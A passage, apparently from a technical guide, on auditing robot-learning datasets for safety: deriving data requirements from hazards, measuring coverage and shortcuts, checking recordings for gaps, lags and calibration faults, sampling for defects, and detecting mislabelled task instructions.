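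Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a self-driving car that might miss a stop sign. They begin with the whole car and ask how many signs it can be allowed to miss per 1,000 miles, how many it will encounter, and how much distance it needs to brake. From the answers they derive a requirement that the detector find any stop sign on the car's route in 95 per cent of the video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. They translate this into a score that engineers can compute for a trained model, and require the model to maintain that score in varying rain, fog, glare and daylight, and when the sign is damaged or partly hidden. Then they write requirements for the data under four criteria.

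Data is relevant when it matches the machine and surroundings in which the model will work. Paterson and colleagues ask for images like those from the car's camera, showing signs used on UK roads. The images in their example come from Germany, so someone has to find and remove the signs that don't apply in the UK.

Completeness means that the data include the full range of conditions. The weather, lighting and sign conditions in the stop-sign example have 1,728 combinations, and the data must include samples of every viable one. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example with 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems can't cover every combination, but they want developers to identify the missing ones and explain why each gap is tolerable.

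Accuracy covers recordings and labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors after its developers replaced three specialists' majority-vote labels with labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication.

Balance refers to how many samples each category has. A dataset with equal numbers in every class can still be imbalanced in something else that matters. In the training data for one model that predicts kidney failure, 93.6 per cent of the patients were men.

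AMLAS is mainly for classifiers that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say they are concerned with conventional models rather than generative ones such as large language models. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a learned component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, the kind of system it was made for. A robot policy fits less well because it outputs movements, and each movement changes what the robot sees next. An auditor can still derive data requirements from hazards, but has to adapt the tests that come at the end of the process.

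### A worked example for a household arm

Suppose a family has a robot arm that puts plates in a dish rack. The numbers below are only illustrative.

One hazard is that the arm traps a hand against the rack. The auditor lists situations that could lead to this. Someone might reach for a cup while the arm is carrying a plate, or steady the rack as the plate comes down. A child might reach up over the edge of the counter, so that only the fingers show.

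The next step is to decide how much of the protection the policy has to provide. Hawkins and colleagues advise taking other safeguards into account. A separate sensor and controller could stop the arm in an emergency, and the policy would then have to keep the arm from getting close enough to need that stop. Its requirement might be that when a hand is within 20 centimetres of the plate's path, the arm holds the plate still until the hand has gone, in at least 95 of 100 trials. The requirement needs this much detail so that it can be checked. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a claim has to state the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the pass mark before anyone can judge the evidence for it.

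| Criterion | Requirement for the training episodes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Home kitchens, with cameras placed as on the finished robot | Compare the list of sites and the camera calibration files with the design |
| Completeness | Every combination of arm movement (reaching, carrying, lowering), the hand's direction (left, right, opposite), visibility (whole, partly hidden) and covering (bare, sleeve, glove) | Count the episodes in each of the 54 combinations |
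| Accuracy | A tag for the moment the hand appears, and a hand that the robot's cameras show before the operator reacts | Two people review a sample of the videos |
| Balance | At least 20 episodes per combination, from several operators and kitchens, plus episodes in which a hand is nearby but not in the way | Count by operator, kitchen and outcome |

The completeness and balance rows together require at least 1,080 episodes with a hand in the way. Suppose the dataset has 1,200, but the auditor sorts them by tag and finds that 1,000 show a bare, fully visible hand coming from the right while the arm carries a plate. The other 53 combinations share 200 episodes, fewer than four each on average. If collecting the rest costs too much, the auditor could accept fewer combinations, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Nine combinations are enough for this grid,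 but the audit could then miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

Some gaps will remain. Nobody should put a child's hand near a moving arm to collect data, just as Hawkins and colleagues don't expect anyone to film children running in front of fast cars. The developer could use a model hand, record the substitution and the reasons for it in the AMLAS data generation log, and forbid the robot to operate while children are in the kitchen until there is better evidence.

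AMLAS also calls for a set of verification data that developers never see and that contains a disproportionate number of difficult cases. Hidden recordings alone are a weak test of a policy, because it may match the operator's actions in a recording and still drift off course when it controls the arm. The auditor should keep some kitchens, gloves and directions of approach out of the training data and test the physical robot in those situations.

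### When nobody planned for the situation

A hazard list helps only if someone thinks of the right situations. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* page of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash. The automated system was in control, and an operator sat in the driver's seat.

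The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never accurately classified her as a pedestrian, according to NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. It changed its classification several times and recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reported. Each change erased its information about her path, so it couldn't predict where she was going, according to *What's my role?* (2024), which draws on the accident report. The car's braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision, KPBS (2019) reported. The operator, whose job was to take over, was looking at a phone.

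These findings indicate that the omission was mainly in the system's design. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and its engineers had chosen to discard an object's history whenever its class changed. The data may also have contributed to the unstable classification, through too few images of people pushing bicycles at night or a set of labels with no suitable class for them, but the findings don't establish either. Better data might have steadied the classification, but a system that kept a record of her path could have predicted her movement even with the wrong class.

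According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This estimate is Uber's own and doesn't show whether the improvement came from new data or new rules. Fortune also reported that the Uber unit that tested the cars had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan.

For the household arm, an auditor should ask which part of the system could meet each requirement before asking for more data. If a policy receives only the current camera images, it has no input indicating that a hand hidden behind a pan is still there, and recording more such episodes won't add that input.

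### Why counting episodes misleads

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) is one of the more thorough studies of how variety in training data affects a policy, with over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 runs on real robots. The team used handheld grippers to record people pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, they collected three datasets: 32 objects in one room, one object in 32 environments, and 32 environments with a different object in each. They recorded 120 demonstrations for each object, environment or pair. They then trained policies on different shares of this data and tested them on objects and environments that were not in it. Testers scored each stage of the task, and the team scaled the total to between 0 and 1.

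With eight training objects, policies scored above 0.8 on new objects, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. Generalizing to new environments was harder. In all three settings, the distance from a perfect score followed a rough power law, shrinking by about the same proportion each time the number of objects or environments doubled. Adding demonstrations had no such steady effect. In one experiment, 16 environments with four objects each supplied over 6,400 demonstrations, but performance levelled off at about 800. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs of environment and object, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair.

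The team then recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, which took four people one afternoon. In eight new environments, the policies succeeded in 87.5 and 90 per cent of trials, respectively.

These results suggest that a dataset of 1,600 demonstrations from 32 rooms would do at least as well in a new room as one of 6,400 from 16 rooms, though an auditor who saw only the number of episodes would rate the larger one higher. The results don't show that 32 rooms are enough in general, because the team tested four fairly simple tasks and one type of policy, and fitted each power law to six points. The team estimates by extrapolation that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs of environment and object, or nearly 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per pair. The tests also didn't include anyone reaching across the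 table, so a score of 0.9 doesn't measure how the policy performs when people's hands are in the way.

The benefit of variety also depended on the model. With half of the pouring data from all 32 pairs, a policy whose image network was pretrained on other images scored 0.90, while the same design trained from scratch scored 0.03. A coverage requirement adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for another. The team also found that a policy's prediction error on held-out recordings often didn't match its performance on the robot, which supports running the final tests on a real robot.

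### Measuring variety

The simplest way to measure coverage is to count distinct things instead of episodes. For objects and scenes, the auditor counts the different plates, racks and kitchens, and notes where each plate starts. Viewpoints can come from the camera calibration files. For operators, the auditor needs an anonymous identifier in each episode and the share of episodes each person recorded. For recoveries, the auditor needs tags marking when the arm left its normal course and when it returned, and for people nearby, tags giving their distance and direction. Many datasets lack tags for recoveries and people nearby, so someone has to watch a sample of the videos before the counting can start.

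Not all of these counts should be as high as possible, because adding operators can add conflicting habits. Varying the starting positions, as Belkhale and colleagues recommend, adds variety without making the operators less consistent.

Where tags are missing, software can estimate visual variety. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, convert the first image of each episode into a list of numbers, a feature vector, with two pretrained image networks. They then compute

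$$S = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{u,v\sim D}\left[e^{-t\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\right]}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of two randomly chosen episodes from dataset $D$, and $t$ sets how similar two images must be to count as near-duplicates. If all the images are identical, $S$ is 1. If the dataset has ten very different scenes in equal numbers, $S$ is about 10, whether it holds a hundred episodes or a hundred thousand.

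Xing and colleagues applied this measure to 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment and found them far less varied than the image collections used to train vision models. Even DROID, whose makers aimed for diversity, was less varied by several orders of magnitude. But the measure misses events that matter for safety. A first image can't show a hand that arrives halfway through the task, or a plate that slips and that the operator catches. Xing and colleagues also say they couldn't precisely measure variety in what a task depends on, such as the positions of target objects. An auditor can use a low value as a warning but can't rely on a high value to show that the data include the hazardous situations.

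### When variety creates shortcuts

Coverage also depends on which conditions occur together. Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the training data. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts, which a policy can learn when each part of a dataset has its own rooms, camera positions and tasks. The policy can then tell from the background which task to do and ignore the instruction.

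They calculate how strong such a link is for a simplified dataset made of two equally large collections that share no viewpoints and no objects:

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

$\bar I$ is 1 if the viewpoint determines the object and 0 if it gives no information about it. $C$ adds up the variety of viewpoints and objects within each of the two collections, in bits. With one viewpoint and one object in each collection, $C$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common objects in each, each of the four terms in $C$ is 2 bits, so $C$ is 8 and $\bar I$ falls to one third. More variety within the collections weakens the shortcut but can't remove it while they have no viewpoints or objects in common.

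Overlap between collections further weakens the link between viewpoint and object. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on this link that falls to zero once both collections contain the same viewpoints and objects, but this can hold only if the proportions are right as well. Suppose 90 per cent of one collection comes from the left camera and 90 per cent of it shows cups, while the other has the same shares for the right camera and plates. Both cameras and both objects appear in both collections, yet a policy that guesses the object from the camera will be right 82 per cent of the time. An auditor should therefore tabulate how often each task occurs with each camera, room and operator, because a list of what is present won't reveal such links.

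In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained three kinds of policy on two collections, each with its own range of camera angles and its own object positions, and then tested them with the pairings swapped. When the collections were narrow and far apart, the policies relied on the camera angle and never succeeded. Widening the collections or bringing them closer together generally reduced this reliance. But adding viewpoints did not always help. In another test, they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, and one policy's success on the swapped pairings dropped to zero.

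Researchers also fine-tuned π0, a VLA, on a real robot arm with two cameras. In the training data, each camera had recorded a different object and instruction. When the researchers swapped these pairings in testing, the policy succeeded 20 per cent of the time. Adding demonstrations of a third object recorded from both cameras raised success to 75 per cent. The original two objects still had one camera each, but the policy could learn from the new episodes that the task didn't depend on the camera. A second remedy, generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera's position, raised success from 20 to 55 per cent. The first remedy also enlarged the dataset, so some of its gain may come from the additional demonstrations.

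This appears to conflict with the scaling study, which recommends a different object for every environment and so ties object to environment completely. The pairing worked there because each policy had only one task. A policy that had to pour water in every room gained nothing by recognizing the room. For a policy that takes instructions, recording a different task in each kitchen would repeat the design that failed with ten viewpoints. Likewise, if all the dish-rack episodes with hands come from one kitchen, the policy may learn to pause in that kitchen and carry on everywhere else. Influence methods, which trace a policy's behaviour back to particular demonstrations, may help find such a shortcut after training.

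### Episodes that succeed unsafely

Some episodes fill a cell in the coverage grid with the wrong behaviour. For example, the arm may put a plate in the rack but pass it two centimetres from someone's fingers, or press it down hard enough to crack it. These episodes are successes under an outcome label, and they count towards coverage as good examples of working near people.

To find them, the auditor needs limits from the hazard analysis, such as a minimum distance to a hand, a maximum speed near people and a maximum contact force. Distance and speed can come from video and joint readings. Force is harder to check because many datasets have no force readings. But when a stiff arm presses on something, the commanded position lies beyond the measured one, and the gap can be used to estimate the force. If the controller pushes with 2,000 newtons per metre of difference, a two-centimetre gap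 means about 40 newtons. An auditor can look for large gaps while the gripper is slow and in contact, since a gap during fast movement may only be lag. This method doesn't work for recordings from handheld grippers without force or joint sensors.

The choice of action label probably affects whether a policy copies the operator's force. A policy trained on commanded positions learns to aim beyond the surface and will press on it as the operator did, if the controller is equally stiff. One trained on measured positions would aim for the surface itself and press less, perhaps too little to close a stiff drawer.

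Maniformer provides only indirect evidence on whether policies copy excessive force. Its policies copied detours more fully than shaky movements, which suggests that they would also learn to press too hard if the demonstrations did so at the same point in every episode. But the team didn't train policies on its contact-force recordings, so the experiments don't show whether removing forceful episodes makes a robot gentler, or how much doing so would reduce task success.

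A developer can test this by training two policies on different datasets and comparing the peak force in each run. The datasets are the same size and cover the same situations, but one includes the forceful episodes and the other replaces them with gentle ones. If the developer records only whether each run exceeded the force limit, detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per cent of runs would take about 200 runs of each policy.

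Until such a test exists for the robot, an auditor should be wary of simply deleting near misses. They tend to happen in cramped scenes with people close by, which the dataset has least of. If 15 of the 20 episodes in one cell come too close to the hand, deleting them leaves five, and the policy may behave worse there than before. It is better to record the same situation again with a safe margin. Where an operator came too close and then backed away properly, the developer can leave the approach out of the training loss and keep the retreat, which is probably one of the dataset's few examples of recovery near a person.

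## Checking recordings as they are collected

An episode is easy to record again while the robot, operator and objects are still in the room. Months later, someone may have moved the cameras or recalibrated the arm, so developers should check recordings on the day they make them. They should run automatic checks first, because a reviewer can't judge a video that won't open or is out of sync with the joint readings.

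When a check finds a fault, the developer can repair the episode, record it again or discard it. Repair makes sense if other recorded data determine the correct value. If they don't, and the dataset needs that situation, the developer should stage it again. In every case, the developer should keep the original recording. Ye and colleagues only flag suspect frames, so users can apply their own rules. However, training software must not join the frames on either side of a flagged stretch, because the arm would then seem to jump.

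### Files and metadata

To check completeness, an auditor opens every file, plays every video to its last frame and compares the episodes with the operators' log. The auditor should repeat this after every copy or conversion. The DROID team accidentally left out 20 per cent of its episodes when it blurred faces and copied the raw recordings to a public server, according to an undated notice in DROID's *Exploring the Dataset*. The version formatted for training was complete, so two laboratories could both report using DROID but have worked with different episodes. A team can fix an incomplete copy by copying the files again while the originals exist, but it has to make a new recording if an original is damaged beyond recovery.

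Video and joint data may also differ in length. *Uranus* (2026), a report on simulation software that draws on existing robot datasets, describes such mismatches as frequent. Its developers align the two streams by their timestamps and remove episodes with synchronization errors. Stretching the shorter stream to fit the longer could misalign them. If a camera running at 30 frames per second started ten frames late, stretching its video would leave the beginning of the episode a third of a second out of step, while the end looked correct.

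The metadata must also match the recorded values. In *ZERITH V2.5*, Han, Ruby and colleagues (2026) describe cleaning four public datasets to train policies for the company Zerith Robotics. One of the datasets, AgiBot World Beta, had inconsistent gripper units. If one file gives the gripper's opening in metres and another gives it on a scale from 0 to 1, a reading of 0.08 could mean fully open or nearly shut. Converting the readings to the same unit fixes this without losing any information.

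Some mismatches are in what the numbers mean. The survey *Physical AI* gives the example of combining positions measured relative to the robot's base 15 times a second with movements commanded relative to the camera 10 times a second. The two would look alike in a shared file format, but they would not be equivalent. State and action columns that match exactly are also a warning sign, because a real arm lags behind its commands. If the commands are lost, the developer can use the next measured position as the action, but should label it as measured.

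Ye and colleagues also test whether the recorded numbers are consistent. They calculate the gripper's pose from the joint angles and flag frames in which the recorded pose differs by more than 1 centimetre or 2 degrees. Their limits for extreme values are much looser. They take the range that contains the middle 98 per cent of a joint's readings and extend it by ten times its width on each side. If that range is −1 to 1 radians, the limits are −21 and 21, more than three full turns in each direction. Such limits will find corrupted numbers with few false alarms, but they will miss a joint reading that is wrong by a few degrees.

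### Gaps and lags

Timestamps should rise in nearly equal steps. Jumps, repeated values and frozen images all suggest lost data. Clocks can also drift. In *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a collection of first-person phone videos of skilled work, the recorded time differs from the time implied by the nominal frame rate by a median of 0.017 seconds over an episode, but by at least 0.155 seconds in the worst 5 per cent of episodes. Calculating a frame's time from its number instead of reading its timestamp introduces this error.

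Han and colleagues fill gaps of up to 14 frames in the non-video streams by interpolation and reject longer ones. At 30 frames per second, 14 frames is nearly half a second, long enough for a gripper to close. Interpolation is reasonable while the arm moves through empty space, but near contact the developer should mark the stretch as invalid or record the episode again.

A lag between the camera and the joints is harder to notice, because each stream can be perfectly regular by itself. The resulting position error is the hand's speed multiplied by the lag:

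$$0.5\ \text{m/s} \times 0.050\ \text{s} = 0.025\ \text{m}$$

When a robot's hand moves at 50 centimetres per second, a camera that runs 50 milliseconds late pairs each image with a hand position 2.5 centimetres further along, which could put a plate in the wrong slot of a dish rack. If the hand slows to 5 centimetres per second near the rack, the error shrinks to 2.5 millimetres.

Real lags can be larger. *FELT* (2026), which generates touch signals from video, measured a camera delay of 0.315 seconds, which would cause an error of almost 16 centimetres at the same speed. Han and colleagues found a delay of about one second in AgiBot World Beta.

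One way to measure a lag is to film a clock. *Hoi!* (2025), a dataset about handling articulated objects, showed every camera a QR code containing the current time. The difference between the time in the code and the camera's own timestamp is that camera's offset. The code changed 25 times a second, so a single reading can be off by up to 40 milliseconds, nearly as much as the lag in the worked example. Several readings would reduce this uncertainty, and another at the end of the session would reveal drift. Someone who receives a finished dataset can instead estimate the lag by finding the time shift that best aligns the arm's movement in the video with its movement in the joint data.

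Checks that compare commanded and measured motion can miss a constant lag. Ye and colleagues' software aligns the two before testing whether they agree, searching up to 15 frames in either direction for the best match. This prevents false alarms from ordinary delays, but it also hides any constant delay of up to half a second at 30 frames per second.

The developer can fix a constant lag by shifting one stream. If the lag varies unpredictably within an episode, the developer should discard the episode or record it again. Before correcting anything, the developer should measure the same lag on the robot that will run the policy. If that robot's images also arrive 50 milliseconds late, training on aligned data would create a mismatch between training and deployment.

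### Calibration

Camera calibration describes where each camera sits relative to the robot and how its lens projects the scene. DROID's first release had noisy calibrations, and its maintainers later calculated more accurate ones for about 36,000 episodes. They also explain how to convert the gripper's recorded position into a point in the image, which gives auditors a simple test. If the point misses the gripper even when the arm is still, the calibration is probably wrong. If the point matches the gripper at rest but drifts off it when the arm moves, the likely cause is a lag between the recorded positions and the images. Uranus projects the whole arm into each camera view and removes episodes in which the projection doesn't match the arm's outline in the image.

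One calibration file per robot may not be enough. In *ACME* (2026), a dataset of robots moving among people, one team corrected the calibration by hand for each session because transport had shifted the sensors. At another site, a mounting problem let the camera move during a few recordings. No single calibration fits a recording like that, but the recording may still be usable for a policy that takes only images and joint angles as input, not the camera's position.

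Joint-zero offsets can sharply reduce a policy's success and need a separate check. Comparing the gripper's recorded position with the joint angles will not reveal an offset if the recording software calculated that position from those angles. The operator should therefore move the arm to a known pose at the start of each session and save the joint readings. Overlaying the arm's calculated position on the camera image can also help, since a 4-degree error at the shoulder shifts the calculated position of a gripper 60 centimetres from that joint by about 4 centimetres. Software can subtract a constant offset once it has been measured.

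### Idle stretches

When a robot is idle, its joint readings and commands stay nearly constant. *Training on DROID*, openpi's guide to training Physical Intelligence's models, reports that the DROID dataset contains many idle time steps, partly because of its virtual-reality controls. The openpi developers' filter skips any time step after which the next chunk of actions would be mostly idle. They say filtering improved their policies significantly, but they give no figures. The filter's list of time steps works only for version 1.0.1 of the dataset, so anyone using another version has to recalculate it.

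In *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) used the same annotations to prepare DROID for an open VLA. They kept episodes marked successful that had at least one language instruction and, within those, only unbroken stretches of non-idle actions lasting at least a second. This left 74,604 episodes and about 17.8 million frames. Since DROID has roughly 75,000 successful episodes with instructions, the idle filter must have mostly shortened episodes rather than removing whole ones.

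For a robot that works near people, this filter could remove the safest behaviour in the dataset. The dish-rack arm described earlier has to hold a plate still until a person's hand has gone. Software that measures only movement would count that wait as idle time, and the filtered data would contain few examples of it for training a policy. Developers should mark idle stretches, exempt those with a reason such as a nearby hand, and then remove the rest from training.

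### Automatic rules for a whole trial

In *PUPPET*, Vats, Groshev and colleagues (2026) combined several checks into a report that their software produces as soon as a trial ends. They note that no established standard exists for validating teleoperated robot data, so they turned four quality dimensions from earlier research into six families of rules, with thresholds for their own task.

| Rule family | What triggers it |
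|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing files, data streams or metadata, or too few samples |
| Continuity | A required stream more than 50% missing, the gripper's pose more than 90% missing, or a gap of over 1 second |
| Object tracking | In a successful trial, an object path under 2 cm, or movement under 5 mm on every axis |
| Robot motion | Too little of the expected movement, or extreme joint jerk |
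| Technician's help | More than two minor interventions, a major one after the practice trial, or inconsistent notes about them |
| Consistency | Time, path length, gripper chatter or jerk varying too much between repeated trials |

A trial fails if essential data are missing or corrupted. Other problems send it to a person for review.

Thirty participants used a mobile robot to move a plastic cylinder from a table to a shelf, working either in the room or remotely, through camera feeds on a monitor or in virtual reality. Every trial succeeded, but the rules passed only 66.0 per cent of the monitor trials and 85.6 per cent of the virtual reality trials. The gap may partly reflect help from technicians, which the rules penalize, rather than much worse recordings. After practice, technicians had to help in about a third of the monitor trials, compared with a tenth of those in virtual reality.

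Missing data on the object's position affected 10.3 per cent of trials in the room and 6.7 per cent of monitor trials, but none in virtual reality. Vats and colleagues suggest that participants noticed when the tracked object froze or vanished from the virtual scene. A live display of the data being recorded could let operators notice such faults too, then stop and restart.

Other projects shouldn't copy the thresholds unchanged. They allow a gap of 0.9 seconds, in which a hand moving at half a metre per second would travel 45 centimetres. Vats and colleagues chose the thresholds to identify unusable experimental records and didn't train policies on the data.

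### Reviewing the video

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMIND 2.0*, describe a more labour-intensive procedure for a dataset of about 310,000 trajectories from two-armed robots. At the end of each day, staff check a random subset and report problems to the operators. Even a small subset can reveal a common fault. If half of the day's episodes are bad, a random sample of five has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one bad episode.

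Quality-control staff then review the remaining videos in three stages. They scan each one quickly for lost or frozen frames, then watch it frame by frame or in slow motion and check it against twelve criteria. Finally, they log the time and nature of each fault and mark the episode to be discarded, corrected or re-recorded. The logs also help staff trace the causes of faults. For example, repeated collisions before a grasp may mean that the gripper is misaligned.

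Two of the twelve criteria cover recording faults: data anomalies such as frozen frames, and camera artefacts such as flicker. One covers a shaking arm, and the other nine cover how the operator worked: unintended contact, collisions before the grasp, displaced objects, repeated grasps, failed placements, jerky motion, detours, excessive speed, and departures from the protocol, such as not returning to the home pose.

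Recordings need numerical checks even if someone watches the video of every episode. In RoboMIND 2.0, Han and colleagues found corrupted files, poses recorded as zero, duplicated state and action values, and control delays. Most of these faults can occur in an episode whose video looks normal.

Strict criteria can also remove useful episodes. An operator who misses a plate and grasps it again has demonstrated a recovery, which a policy may need. In *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026), reviewers rejected demonstrations when a large part of a person's body entered the robot's view. This rule suits a task without people, but it would delete many of the dish-rack episodes that show someone reaching across. The reviewers also rejected demonstrations with delays of 300 milliseconds or more between the operator's input and the robot's movement. This limit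 may be too high, since Maniformer found that an extra 200 milliseconds roughly doubled the time operators needed for a reaching task.

### What a sample can show

Many teams can't watch every video, so they review a random sample. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 episodes and finds no defects. If the true defect rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

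$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.01$$

The reviewer found no defects, so the defect rate is probably below 1 per cent, but a dataset of 100,000 episodes could still contain up to about 1,000 bad ones. If the reviewer had found one defect, the upper limit would be about 1.6 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every defect. If the reviewer notices only a share $s$ of them, the chance of finding none becomes $(1-sp)^{300}$, and the limit rises to about $0.01/s$. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of defects can rule out only rates above 1.4 per cent, or 1,400 bad episodes. One who catches half can rule out rates above 2 per cent, and would have to watch about 600 clean episodes to bring the limit back to 1 per cent. For a fault that doesn't show in the video, such as duplicated joint values, $s$ is zero and the sample provides no limit.

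To estimate $s$, the auditor can mix known faulty episodes into the sample without telling the reviewer. If the reviewer finds 35 of 50, the estimate is 70 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be between 56 and 81 per cent. The planted episodes should include subtle faults, and the auditor should estimate $s$ separately for each type of fault.

How the auditor draws the sample matters too, because faults often come in groups. A loose camera can spoil a whole afternoon's recordings. Suppose 100,000 episodes come from 1,000 sessions of equal size, and ten of those sessions are entirely bad. A random sample of 300 episodes from the whole dataset would include a bad one about 95 per cent of the time. A sample of 30 episodes from each of ten random sessions would include one only about 10 per cent of the time, although the auditor watches just as many videos.

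An auditor also learns little about rare situations from a random sample. If the dataset contains the 1,080 episodes that the dish-rack plan requires with a hand in the way, only about three of them will appear among the 300 sampled. The auditor should review all 1,080 separately.

### Published defect rates

The few published figures are hard to compare, because each team defines a defect differently.

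| Recordings | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ABC-130k, 130,688 records (Han and colleagues) | Gaps in non-video streams | 73.0% repairable, 5.1% rejected |
| ABC-130k, same records | Timestamp overlap | 30.6% repairable, 2.8% rejected |
| ABC-130k, same records | Lost camera frames | 2.6% rejected |
| ABC-130k, 2,716 hours (Ye and colleagues) | Sudden motion, extreme values and inconsistent readings | 0.2% of hours excluded |
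| *HubEgo-100K* | A frame interval over 1.5 times normal | 5.5% of episodes |
| Monitor trials (Vats and colleagues) | Any of the six rule families | 34.0% sent for review |

One team found almost no faults in ABC-130k, but only about a fifth of its records passed another team's check for gaps. The teams processed different amounts of the dataset, but their results probably differ mainly because they looked for different faults. Auditors should therefore report the exact rule and threshold with any defect rate.

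Repairing recordings instead of discarding them can also make a dataset much larger. When Han and colleagues only filtered ABC-130k, they kept 2,363 hours. Interpolating gaps and realigning streams recovered another 501 hours, for a total of 2,864. But they didn't measure whether individual repairs affected the success of their policies. To find out, a developer could train one policy on the 2,363 hours that needed no repair, and another on 1,862 of those hours plus the 501 repaired ones. Both policies would have the same amount of data, so a clear difference in success would more likely come from the repairs.

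## Checking task instructions and outcome labels

A smooth, accurately recorded demonstration can have the wrong instruction, like the plate episode described earlier with the label "Put the cup in the rack". Checks on files, timestamps and motion miss this error, and a success check may miss it too if it tests only whether the object ended up in the rack. *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) calls this an instruction–trajectory mismatch.

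If task instructions often don't match what the robot does in the recordings, the policy is less likely to learn to use the instructions and may instead rely on a shortcut, such as the layout of the scene. In a large dataset, software has to find most of these mismatches.

### Comparing an episode with others like it

Holk and colleagues designed Multimodal Probabilistic Fusion (MMPF) for datasets in which most labels are correct. The method compares the robot's sensor data, which tends to be similar across episodes of the same task. If an episode labelled "cup" resembles the episodes labelled "plate", its label is probably wrong.

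A neural network first turns each sensor's recording of an episode into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar episodes get similar lists. The team used a pretrained network for video. They found no comparable network for joint readings and actions, so they trained a small one on the dataset being audited. That network never received the instructions, so wrong ones could not influence it.

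The next step measures neighbour agreement. For episode $i$ and sensor $m$, the software finds the 30 nearest other episodes, $N$, and lets each vote for its recorded label $\tilde y_j$:

$$p^{\text{near}}_m(y\mid i)=\frac{\sum_{j\in N} w_{ij}\,\mathbf 1[\tilde y_j=y]}{\sum_{j\in N} w_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/\sigma_m}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two episodes and $\sigma_m$ is the average distance for that sensor, so closer neighbours count for more. The software also calculates a prototype $\mu_{y,m}$ for each task, which is the average embedding of all episodes with that label, and measures how far the episode's embedding $z_{i,m}$ lies from it:

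$$p^{\text{proto}}_m(y\mid i)\propto e^{-\lVert z_{i,m}-\mu_{y,m}\rVert/\tau_m}$$

where $\tau_m$ is the average distance to a prototype. With the equal weighting that the team used, the two results combine as

$$p_m(y\mid i)\propto\sqrt{p^{\text{near}}_m(y\mid i)\;p^{\text{proto}}_m(y\mid i)}$$

so a task scores well only if both support it. A tiny added constant prevents zeros.

Some sensors say little about some tasks. The method therefore gives each sensor a reliability based on entropy, $H=-\sum_y p_m\ln p_m$, which is highest when all $C$ tasks look equally likely. The final step multiplies the sensors' results together, using reliability as an exponent:

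$$r_{i,m}=1-\frac{H(p_m)}{\ln C},\qquad p(y\mid i)\propto\prod_m p_m(y\mid i)^{\,r_{i,m}}$$

Suppose a dataset has three tasks, and the mislabelled plate episode has a camera recording and joint readings. All neighbours are equally far away. Of the camera recording's 30 neighbours, 27 are labelled "plate", two "cup" and one "wipe the counter". For the joint readings, the counts are 11, 13 and 6, in the same order.

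| | Plate | Cup | Wipe | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, neighbours | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | |
| Camera, prototypes | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Camera, combined | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Joints, neighbours | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.20 | |
| Joints, prototypes | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | |
| Joints, combined | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Both sensors | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 | |

The joint data favour "cup" only slightly, because the arm moves in much the same way for both objects, and they have only a twelfth of the camera's weight. "Plate" therefore scores highest, so the software flags the episode and suggests "plate" as the new label. Both exponents are well below 1, which pulls the labels' scores closer together, so an auditor should not read 0.48 as the probability that the suggestion is right.

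Combining sensors helped only a little in the team's tests. On a dataset of bottles and mugs, the full method had an F1 score of 91.8, compared with 90.7 using only the cameras and 90.4 using only the joints. F1 combines the share of flagged episodes that are faulty with the share of faulty episodes that get flagged. With prototypes alone, two out of three flags were false alarms.

Low sensor reliability can also reveal that a camera missed part of the scene. This happened in a tenth of the bottle and mug episodes because the operator had neglected the head camera. Flagging every episode with a reliability below 0.1 caught 30 per cent of these, and raising the limit to 0.2 caught 78 per cent with few extra false alarms.

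### Tests with injected errors

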